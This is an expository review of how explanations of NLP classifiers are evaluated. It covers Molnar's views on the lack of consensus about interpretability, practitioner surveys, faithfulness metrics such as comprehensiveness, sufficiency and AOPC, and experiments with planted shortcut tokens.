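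Finally, the user has to choose a baseline. Deleting tokens can leave an implausible sentence. The user can instead replace several tokens as a unit, such as swapping the three that make up "Palm Coast" for the name of another place. The sentence stays natural, but the attribution then measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than the other place, not the effect of naming a place at all. Molnar regards the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage, because users can pick replacements that match what they want to know.

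## Molnar on the lack of consensus about measurement

Choosing among several attribution methods and baselines requires a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Molnar has doubted for years that researchers agree on one, in successive editions of *Interpretable Machine Learning* and in a paper with two colleagues, though his stated reasons have changed.

### From missing consensus to missing ground truth

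An early edition of Molnar's book opens its chapter *Interpretability* with "There is no mathematical definition of interpretability." In a later version, Molnar writes only that the term is difficult to define mathematically. The weaker statement is safer, because formal definitions have existed since at least 2017.

The broadest statement is in *Evaluation of Interpretability*, a section of the second edition (2022). Molnar writes that researchers have "no real consensus about what interpretability is in machine learning", and that it isn't clear how to measure it. Even if researchers all defined interpretability as the ability to predict a model's output, they could still disagree about whether to test people on typical or difficult texts, and whether speed should count.

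In *Interpretable Machine Learning – A Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) thought that the field was approaching "a state of readiness and stability", with many methods available as open-source software. But among its challenges they listed the lack of a rigorous definition of interpretability that the community accepts. They compared explanation with prediction. One can evaluate a classifier's predictions by counting how many differ from the correct labels of the test texts. Evaluating an explanation in the same way would require the correct explanation, which nobody knows. Researchers have instead proposed a growing number of separate quantities, such as the sparsity of an explanation, its fidelity, and a user's ability to run the model by hand. The paper calls for a best practice but doesn't propose one.

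In the third edition, published in March 2025, Molnar puts the missing ground truth first. The chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* explains that evaluation is generally difficult because there is no ground truth. As someone who did a PhD in the field, Molnar finds this especially annoying because machine-learning researchers expect a benchmark for everything.

The sentence about consensus is gone from this chapter, although the passage that followed it is almost unchanged. The sentence is also absent from the new edition's *Introduction*, *Goals of Interpretability*, *Methods Overview*, and *The Future of Interpretability*. It may survive elsewhere in the book, but it no longer introduces the subject of measurement. This does not necessarily mean that Molnar now sees a consensus. On the third edition's front page, Molnar describes a reorganization that made the introductory part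 leaner, and the material on evaluation has moved from the opening chapters to chapter 32. Molnar still writes there that it is not clear how to measure all the properties of a good explanation correctly.

Researchers could overcome the lack of consensus by adopting a convention, but that would not give them a ground truth, a correct explanation to compare others with. Molnar allows that simulated data can yield "something resembling a ground truth". However, a model may not learn the rule behind the data, as happened with the transformers that Leemann and colleagues trained on texts with fixed word weights. An explanation that returned those weights would have been wrong about the models, even though it described the data correctly.

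Even complete knowledge of a model may not be enough to choose between two scores for the same word. The scores for "bad" in "not bad", 0.4 and 0.0, measure different things, so neither more data nor closer study of the model could settle the choice between them.

### Three levels of evaluation

Both editions present Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 scheme, which sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. For example, it could be applied to a hypothetical classifier that flags abusive forum comments and highlights the words that contributed most to each flag.

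At the *application level*, the intended users test the explanation in the real product. Some of the forum's moderators would work with the highlights and others without them. Researchers would then compare how quickly each group decides and how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal. Molnar recommends comparing the explanations with those a human would give for the same decision, so a third group could see words highlighted by an experienced moderator.

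At the *human level*, laypeople replace the experts and the task is simpler. Participants might see two sets of highlights for the same comment and choose the one that better explains why it was flagged. Such a study costs less, and participants are easier to find.

The *function level* involves no people. If earlier studies had found that people understand short explanations better, researchers could rate each method by how few words it highlights. Molnar's example is rating decision trees by their depth, where a shorter tree rates better as long as it doesn't predict much worse. The equivalent condition for the forum would be that the highlighted words still account for most of the classifier's score.

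The method that does best at one of the three levels may not do best at another. Suppose one method highlights only the slur in a comment, while another also highlights the words around it. The first does better at the function level, and laypeople may prefer it. But the moderators can already see the slur. They have to decide whether the writer was insulting someone or quoting an insult, and only the second method can show them whether the classifier used the context.

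Molnar notes that function-level scores work best when someone has already evaluated the same kind of model at the human level. Without such a study, it is unclear whether highlighting fewer words helps people.

The scheme also leaves open what researchers should measure. They can delete the highlighted words and record how far the classifier's score falls. This requires no participants, so it belongs to the function level, as counting words does. But the deletion test checks whether the explanation matches the model, whereas the word count is a substitute for testing whether people understand the explanation.

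### Properties of a good explanation

Molnar draws on a list of properties by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) to describe what to measure. Four of them describe explanation methods. *Expressive power* is the form of explanation a method can produce. For example, an attribution can only give each word a number, while a rule can state that "bad" counts as praise after "not". *Translucency* is how much a method relies on the model's internals, and *portability* is the range of models it works with. Methods that rely more on internals, such as model-specific ones, usually work with fewer models than model-agnostic methods. *Algorithmic complexity* is how much computation an explanation takes, which is far more for exact Shapley values than for attention weights.

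The other nine describe individual explanations. The examples in the table apply them to text.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the explanation, used as a model, predicts the correct labels of new data | LIME's word weights used to label new reviews |
| Fidelity | How closely the explanation reproduces the classifier's outputs | A LIME model that gives 0.6 where the classifier gives 0.8 |
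| Consistency | How similar the explanations are for different models with similar predictions | Highlights for BERT and RoBERTa on the same review |
| Stability | How similar the explanations of one model are for similar texts | Highlights before and after someone corrects a typo |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand the explanation | Readers' success at predicting the label |
| Certainty | Whether the explanation reflects how confident the model is | A note that the model is unsure of its 0.8 |
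| Degree of importance | Whether the explanation shows which of its parts matter most | Ranked words instead of plain highlights |
| Novelty | Whether the explanation reveals that the text is unlike the training data | A warning when a review classifier receives a contract |
| Representativeness | How many cases the explanation covers | One review or the whole dataset |

Accuracy and fidelity are closely related. If a classifier with two labels is right on 95% of texts and the explanation agrees with it on 90%, the explanation must be right on between 85% and 95%. But the two conflict on texts the classifier gets wrong, because an explanation with high fidelity has to reproduce the mistakes. According to Molnar, only fidelity matters if the goal is to explain what the model does.

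Molnar calls consistency "somewhat tricky" because of the Rashomon effect. A method that gave the same explanation for Verma's linear classifiers with and without the "Reuters" tag would be highly consistent, but it would be wrong about at least one of them. Molnar concludes that consistency is desirable only if the models rely on similar relationships. But users often hope to learn this from the explanations, and without knowing it they can't easily interpret a consistency score. A method can also easily get a perfect score by ignoring the model, for example by highlighting every adjective in the text regardless of which classifier it is explaining.

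Stability has a similar weakness, although Molnar writes that high stability is "always desirable". The definition makes an exception for small changes to the text that strongly change the prediction, but a small change can also alter the basis for a prediction while the prediction stays the same. Suppose a classifier uses the "Reuters" tag when an article has one and house style otherwise. If someone deletes the tag from a genuine article, the classifier still labels it genuine, but now because of its style. A correct explanation should then change a lot. Low stability is a fault when it comes from the explanation method, as when LIME draws a different random sample of altered texts and returns different weights.

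Molnar calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room" because it is extremely important but difficult to define and measure. One suggestion is to count the parts of an explanation, such as the features with a non-zero weight. Another is to test how well people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. The two measures can give different results. An explanation of three tokens is very short, but readers may learn little from it if the tokens are fragments of words. Molnar adds that the features themselves have to be comprehensible, and that many people think comprehensibility depends on the audience. If so, the same explanation can score differently with different kinds of reader.

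### What researchers claim to measure

One way to check Molnar's claim about the lack of consensus is to look at what researchers publish. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers from six recent editions of the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability", then used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that mainly studied how to explain models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. As a check, they repeated the analysis on papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a conference on language processing.

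| What the paper claims to do | Machine-learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66% |
| Define interpretability or explainability mathematically | 11% | 4% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 20% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 55% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 20% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% | 14% |

More papers proposed a new metric than defined what they were trying to achieve. This fits Molnar's description of a field with no agreed definition or measure, though a count of claims cannot directly measure whether researchers agree. The ACL papers contained even fewer definitions but more studies with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are also more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include.

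Some of the figures are uncertain. The question about definitions concerned interpretability or explainability as a whole, so a paper that precisely defined a narrower property, such as stability, may have been counted as lacking a definition. To check the LLM, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% is as large as the shares of papers with definitions and user studies, and could distort those shares badly if most errors were in the same direction. The share with user studies was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, which makes large random errors unlikely but does not rule out a systematic one.

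Some of the 44% of papers without a faithfulness test may not have needed one. About half of the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design. People read these models directly, so there may be no separate explanation to test. But the 56% includes every paper that claimed to test faithfulness, however weak its test.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods. One objection is that practice often comes before theory. In deep learning, people found successful architectures and algorithms well before anyone could explain their success, and agreement about explanations might emerge in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is unlikely because deep-learning researchers could tell whether a new method was better by its predictive performance on benchmarks, while explanation research has no clear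 signal of that kind. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl described the same difference between prediction and explanation in 2020.

### What users of explanations report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. The paper calls them researchers and practitioners, but 24 worked at universities and only 6 in industry. They named 40 methods in total. The most popular kind was attribution, which 24 people had used, in 16 versions. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research.

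Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed they were because the explanations matched expectations. Only twelve had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study.

The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This can be misleading when a model relies on a shortcut. If a fake-news classifier depends on the word "Reuters", a correct explanation highlights that word, and an expert on disinformation might reject it. An explanation that highlighted emotional language would seem more sensible but would be wrong about the classifier.

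Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part. They also cite earlier research in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

Another nine survey respondents had used only models that are interpretable by design. All nine found these models helpful, but three of them also did not know how to check the quality of the models' explanations, so using an interpretable model evidently does not settle what a good explanation is.

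Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey does not establish this, because its questions were about how people had evaluated explanations, not why they hadn't used a metric. They may have lacked time or not known that suitable metrics existed.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, focused on people who work with text. They interviewed 15 experts between December 2023 and September 2024. Most of the projects the experts described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The participant list has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the limitations section gives nine and six.

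Seven of the 15 thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, while the others distinguished them. The US standards agency NIST (2021) has also argued that they are distinct requirements. The 15 agreed more on what each word means. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, whatever happens inside it, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model itself. The people from industry used the terms more consistently than the academics did.

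Eleven of the 15 said that the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. This is consistent with the more positive answers in the other survey, since a method can help with a project without doing everything its user needs. The interviewees most wanted explanations to be faithful and simple. Many found explanations hard to evaluate, and mentioned the lack of standard metrics and of benchmarks for comparing methods.

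Some interviewees also wanted more datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, to use as ground truth. Molnar's objection applies here too, because the classifier may not have relied on the words a person would.

Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get these 15 interviews, and the people who accepted may have had stronger opinions than those who did not. The researchers say their percentages should not be generalized, but they report that no new themes came up in the later interviews. The study is therefore better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are.

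### Whether different goals explain the different measures

The variety of measures may be less of a problem than it seems, because people want explanations for different purposes. Molnar lists six groups with an interest in a machine-learning system: its creators, its operators, people who make decisions based on its outputs, people affected by those decisions, auditors, and the people whose data trained it. On the forum, a developer looking for shortcuts needs high fidelity and can work through a long list of words. A user whose comment was removed needs a short reason they can contest. Any single score for both purposes would have to weigh fidelity against brevity, and the right balance for the developer would be wrong for the user.

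Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this. They say that the range of methods in their survey may reflect "legitimate variation in tasks and use cases", and they do not call for a universal benchmark. They propose treating properties such as stability and sparsity as hypotheses. Researchers would first have to show that explanations with a better score help people do a particular task better. They could then use the score as a cheaper, partial substitute for further studies of that task. On the forum, this would mean checking whether moderators make better decisions with fewer highlighted words before ranking methods by word count.

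Different goals can justify different measures only if researchers state their goals. Molnar writes in *Goals of Interpretability* that researchers rarely do this when they propose a new method, and admits that the book had no chapter on goals before the third edition. The survey cannot show whether users choose methods to suit their goals, because the reasons it reports for their choices don't include suitability for the goal.

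Different goals also cannot explain why measures conflict when people want the same thing. A developer and an auditor may both want to know whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention several tests of faithfulness for saliency maps, which are attributions for images. Some randomize the model, some alter the input, and others retrain the model. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two researchers with the same purpose can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful.

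## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Researchers who test whether explanations are faithful often define faithfulness differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

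An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would tend to trust the classifier when it was right. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its predictions.

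### The assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can directly compare an explanation with a transformer's reasoning process, so every test of faithfulness relies on something easier to observe. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, without claiming that the assumptions are true.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights, which would be evidence against attention as a faithful explanation.

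The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If someone corrects a typo and the label stays the same, a faithful explanation should hardly change.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that delete the highlighted words and measure how the prediction changes rely on this assumption.

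Each assumption fails for some classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's networks may have computed their predictions differently, in which case different explanations were correct. When the "Reuters" tag is missing, a fake-news classifier can give the same label based on house style instead. In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other. A failed test may therefore mean that either the explanation or the assumption is wrong.

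Jacovi and Goldberg add that counterexamples are too easy to find. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from it somewhere, and one such case is enough to call the method unfaithful. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough to be useful for film reviews but not for question answering.

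### Matching the outputs for the wrong reasons

Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness because it only requires comparing outputs. If the explanation's outputs differ from the classifier's, something is missing from the explanation.

High fidelity is weaker evidence, because a surrogate can reproduce a classifier's labels while relying on different features. Suppose a classifier labels an article genuine if and only if it contains the word "Reuters", and in the test archive those articles and no others open with a city name in capitals. A surrogate that checks only for the city name would agree with the classifier on every article but give the wrong reason every time. Deleting "Reuters" from one of those articles would reveal the difference, since the classifier's label would change and the surrogate's would not.

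More varied test texts show that this surrogate is unfaithful, but they can't detect every unfaithful surrogate. One program could look up the four probabilities of the "not bad" example in a table, while another could calculate them from a formula. The two agree on every possible input, so a description of the table has perfect fidelity to the second program but is false about how it works. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how changing a word would affect the label, but it might matter a good deal to a developer who wants to repair the network's internals.

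### Deleting the rationale, or keeping nothing else

The most common measures of faithfulness for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

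Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed from the text, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale remains, and lower is better. A negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident in its prediction without the rationale.

The invented classifier from the "not bad" example gives a probability of 0.8 to the full phrase, 0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "bad" and 0.5 to a text with neither word.

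| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.0 |
| no words | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.0 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

The word "bad" has a Shapley value of zero and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. For a one-word rationale, comprehensiveness is the same calculation as leaving one word out, so it defines a word's contribution the same way. A researcher who treated 0.4 as the true contribution would count SHAP's zero as an error, even though it is correct under the Shapley definition.

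The table also has odder entries, in which the whole phrase is less comprehensive than either of its words, and keeping no words at all is more sufficient than keeping one. Both results come from the interaction between "not" and "bad", which the linearity assumption rules out.

To score an attribution, one first has to turn it into a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring tokens, as many as people marked on average in that dataset. Because this cut-off is arbitrary, they also average over several. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

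$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr]$$

Here $r_k$ contains the top-scoring tokens up to step $k$, and the $|B| = 5$ steps are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. In "not bad", with one word per step and nothing deleted at $k=0$, deleting "not" first gives $(0 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.33$ and deleting "bad" first gives 0.23. The calculation uses only the ranking of the words, so Shapley values and leaving one word out get the same result because both rank "not" first, even though they give different sizes for every contribution.

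AOPC also refers to several formulas. Han and colleagues use it for the average fall across many texts after deleting a fixed share of the words, and they delete in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) replaces probabilities with their logarithms. Deleting "not" lowers the log-probability by 2.08 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.69, a ratio of three to one, compared with less than two to one for plain probabilities. AOPC values from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

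The first results on the benchmark came from classifiers that combined BERT with a recurrent network. The table gives scores for three of the datasets, averaged over the five cut-offs. The task in FEVER is to check claims against source texts, and the task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Source of the token scores | Film reviews: compr. / suff. | FEVER: compr. / suff. | e-SNLI: compr. / suff. |
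|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

The row of random scores is the most useful one because it shows that attention did no better than random on sufficiency for FEVER, where both scored 0.122, and did worse on e-SNLI. LIME came first in every column, but it had an advantage because it learns its scores from texts with words deleted, and the metrics also delete words.

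### Texts the classifier never saw

The film reviews in this benchmark average 774 tokens. Keeping the top 1% leaves about eight, scattered and out of context, and the classifier never trained on texts like that. If its probability falls, the missing words may have been important, or the classifier may be reacting to a strange input, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. This matters because explanation methods don't all produce equally strange texts. A method that picks out whole phrases leaves a different kind of text from one that picks out scattered function words.

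One partial remedy is to choose the replacement for a deleted word more carefully. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) replaced random parts of documents with several candidates and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least, which for text was the mask token. They reason that every candidate removes the information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the replacement being unfamiliar to the model. But pre-training teaches models like BERT to guess masked words from their neighbours, so the mask token may disturb the model less partly because it lets the model recover more of the removed information.

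**Retraining after removal.** ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, deletes the top-scoring features from both the training and test data and trains a new model for each share of features deleted. Each new model is trained on texts with gaps, so the gaps in the test texts are no longer unlike its training data. DeYoung and colleagues describe their curve as similar in concept, but they reuse the existing model.

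Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it measures how well a new classifier can do without certain words, whereas the explanation was about how the old classifier used them. For example, Verma's linear fake-news classifier did almost as well without the "Reuters" tag, because it could rely on house style instead. An explanation that correctly named "Reuters" as the basis of the original classifier's predictions would therefore score very low on a retraining test.

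**Training on masked text.** Developers can instead mask random words while training the classifier they intend to use. They can then explain that same classifier using texts with gaps, which resemble its training data. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran LIME on BERT with two replacements for deleted words. In seven of nine comparisons, the explanations were better with the token for unknown words, which had appeared in fine-tuning, than with the mask token, which had not. They suspect that this difference in fine-tuning is the reason, but did not test it.

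This remedy does not help with a classifier already in use, because retraining would produce a different classifier. Random masking also rarely removes all the most telling words from a text at once, whereas a comprehensiveness test does.

"Soft" versions of the two measures remove part of the information in each token instead of using a cut-off to delete whole words. In the version that *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes, a token's attribution score determines how much of its embedding is randomly removed. Every token's score therefore affects the result, and the altered input should stay closer to the original.

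Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the soft measures. In the variant they studied, a token's score is the probability of keeping its whole embedding, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight methods on this variant's soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, ranked higher. The other six methods kept between 8 and 21 words.

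Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.5 and keep 70%, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

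With this control, random scores ranked last on soft sufficiency for both models, Llama and Mistral. On soft comprehensiveness, they still ranked above three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's method had the best average on both models, but on one of them it drops to fourth when BoolQ is excluded. Scores on BoolQ are several times higher than on the other four datasets.

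In the curves, the attribution methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept or removed. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods ranked the wrong words highest. Their correction makes the comparison fairer, but they concede that half-erased embeddings may still be unlike any natural text.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

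All of these measures infer what the classifier used from its reactions. Bastings and colleagues instead built their data so that they knew beforehand what the classifier had to use. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, such as "#0" and "#1", and inserted them into copies of real texts. In the simplest version, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1, whatever else the text contains. In a second version, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is also present. In a third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the two harder versions, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

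A model may not learn the rule behind its data, as Leemann and colleagues found, so Bastings and colleagues included two checks. First, a classifier trained with the planted cue had to score close to 100% on test texts whose labels depended only on the cue, and BERT scored at least 99.7% every time. Second, a classifier trained on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts, to show that nothing else in them indicated the label, and it scored 50%.

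They then computed attributions and counted how many of the planted tokens ranked highest, checking the top position for the single token and the top two for the pairs. The table gives the range of this precision over three datasets: short film-review phrases, full film reviews and toxic comments. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
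|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient for a token is a vector with one entry per number in its embedding, and a user has to reduce it to a single score. In BERT, using the vector's length as the score found nearly every planted token, while averaging the entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, missed more than half. Papers usually mention such details only briefly in an appendix, but here they mattered more than the choice between gradients and LIME. The table's results for integrated gradients use a baseline of mask tokens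 for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. With a baseline of zeros, the precision of integrated gradients on BERT was no better than that of gradient times input.

Success on planted shortcuts may not carry over to natural predictions, since within the experiment it often failed to carry over even to a slightly harder shortcut. Gradient times input was perfect at finding single tokens in the LSTM, but its precision was 0.35 on full film reviews when the shortcut required a second token. The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Every figure comes from a single training run.

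Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review once it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". For a developer looking for such cues, the experiment is good evidence in favour of gradient lengths. The evidence is much weaker for a classifier that relies on a newswire's house style, for which there are no correct top two tokens. Like raw attention weights, gradient lengths also can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

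Plain gradients found planted tokens almost perfectly in BERT, but they were among the lowest-ranked methods on most metrics in Saifullah and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods on document models. The two studies may have reduced the gradient vectors differently, and the comparison included models that also process page layout and images. Still, success at finding planted tokens evidently doesn't guarantee good results when researchers delete words from ordinary documents.

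### How far the metrics agree

Two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "superb, brilliant film" a probability of 0.95, and either adjective alone is enough for that. Deleting "film" lowers the probability to 0.93, and "film" alone gets 0.5. As a rationale, "film" scores better on comprehensiveness, with 0.02 against 0 for "superb", because "brilliant" can replace "superb". On sufficiency, where lower is better, "superb" scores much better, with 0 against 0.45.

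Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity tests the numbers in an attribution as well as their order. For a set $D$ of deleted words, it compares the sum of their scores with the actual fall in the output and averages the squared error, so lower is better:

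$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in D}\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-D})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For "not bad", one can compute infidelity by averaging over the deletion of "not", "bad" or both. The Shapley values then have an infidelity of 0.11 and the scores from leaving one word out have 0.21, although comprehensiveness could not distinguish the two. The lowest infidelity any pair of scores can reach is 0.07, with scores of 0.43 and 0.13. LIME gives these scores when each missing word halves a text's weight.

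Saifullah and colleagues ranked 13 explanation methods by nine faithfulness metrics on eight datasets and four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and calculated how well the rankings correlated. Five metrics correlated strongly with each other: sufficiency, two based on perturbation curves, and two that correlate attribution scores with changes in the output. A sixth correlated with them at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a metric called monotonicity did not correlate with any of the others. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and slight noise made it 0 in most cases. Infidelity, measured with a version that adds random noise to the inputs, was nearly the same for almost every method.

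The agreement among the five measures is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation. They all replace features in the same way, so if surprise distorts one, it may distort the others. Occlusion, which hides a few neighbouring words at a time, came out as the most faithful method, but the attributions used the same replacements as the measures, which may have favoured it.

A smaller benchmark on film reviews, however, shows little agreement between metrics. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) scored eight explanation methods on a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with four faithfulness metrics. The published scores give rank correlations between −0.74 and 0.26 for the six pairs of metrics. Plain gradients came first on both soft metrics and last on a metric that measures how quickly performance falls as the top words are removed. DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method,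 came first on that metric and seventh on soft comprehensiveness. The paper's text nonetheless names DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, "particularly on soft metrics".

Part of this disagreement may be noise, since the results come from only one dataset, and on one metric all eight methods scored between 0.488 and 0.515. The bias that Huang and Chan found may also contribute. The two methods with the least sparse scores ranked first and second on soft comprehensiveness, although one of them ranked last on soft sufficiency.

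EvalxNLP is one of several toolkits that let users score explanations without writing the metrics themselves. According to Dhaini and colleagues, the most similar toolkit is ferret, which has five attribution methods and six metrics for text. Captum has 22 attribution methods but only two metrics. Quantus has many metrics, none specific to text, and Inseq explains generated text but has no built-in metrics. EvalxNLP replaced ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the soft versions because its developers considered them more accurate. A user may therefore find that one method scores best in ferret and another in EvalxNLP, even for the same classifier.

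In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) put ten metrics into a common form and prove that a single set of scores is optimal for all of them, provided that scores exist which order every possible deletion correctly. No such scores exist for "not bad". Scores in this framework can't be negative, so "not" and "bad" together must total at least as much as "not" alone, but deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.3, while deleting only "not" lowers it by 0.7. The proof therefore doesn't cover classifiers with interactions of this kind, which are common in language.

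Another approach is to test the metrics themselves. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) relies on a 2022 comparison of six metrics by Chan and colleagues, which favoured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, that study counted how often each metric scored a faithful explanation higher than a random one. This is a sensible minimum, but passing it doesn't show that a metric can correctly rank two serious explanations.

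Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement is not measurement error, because a rationale can mean two different things. It can mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. In "superb, brilliant film", "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it because "brilliant" is enough too. More accurate measurement would therefore not make the two metrics agree. This argument fits the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency better than it fits Saifullah and colleagues' results for monotonicity, which look like a failure of the metric itself.

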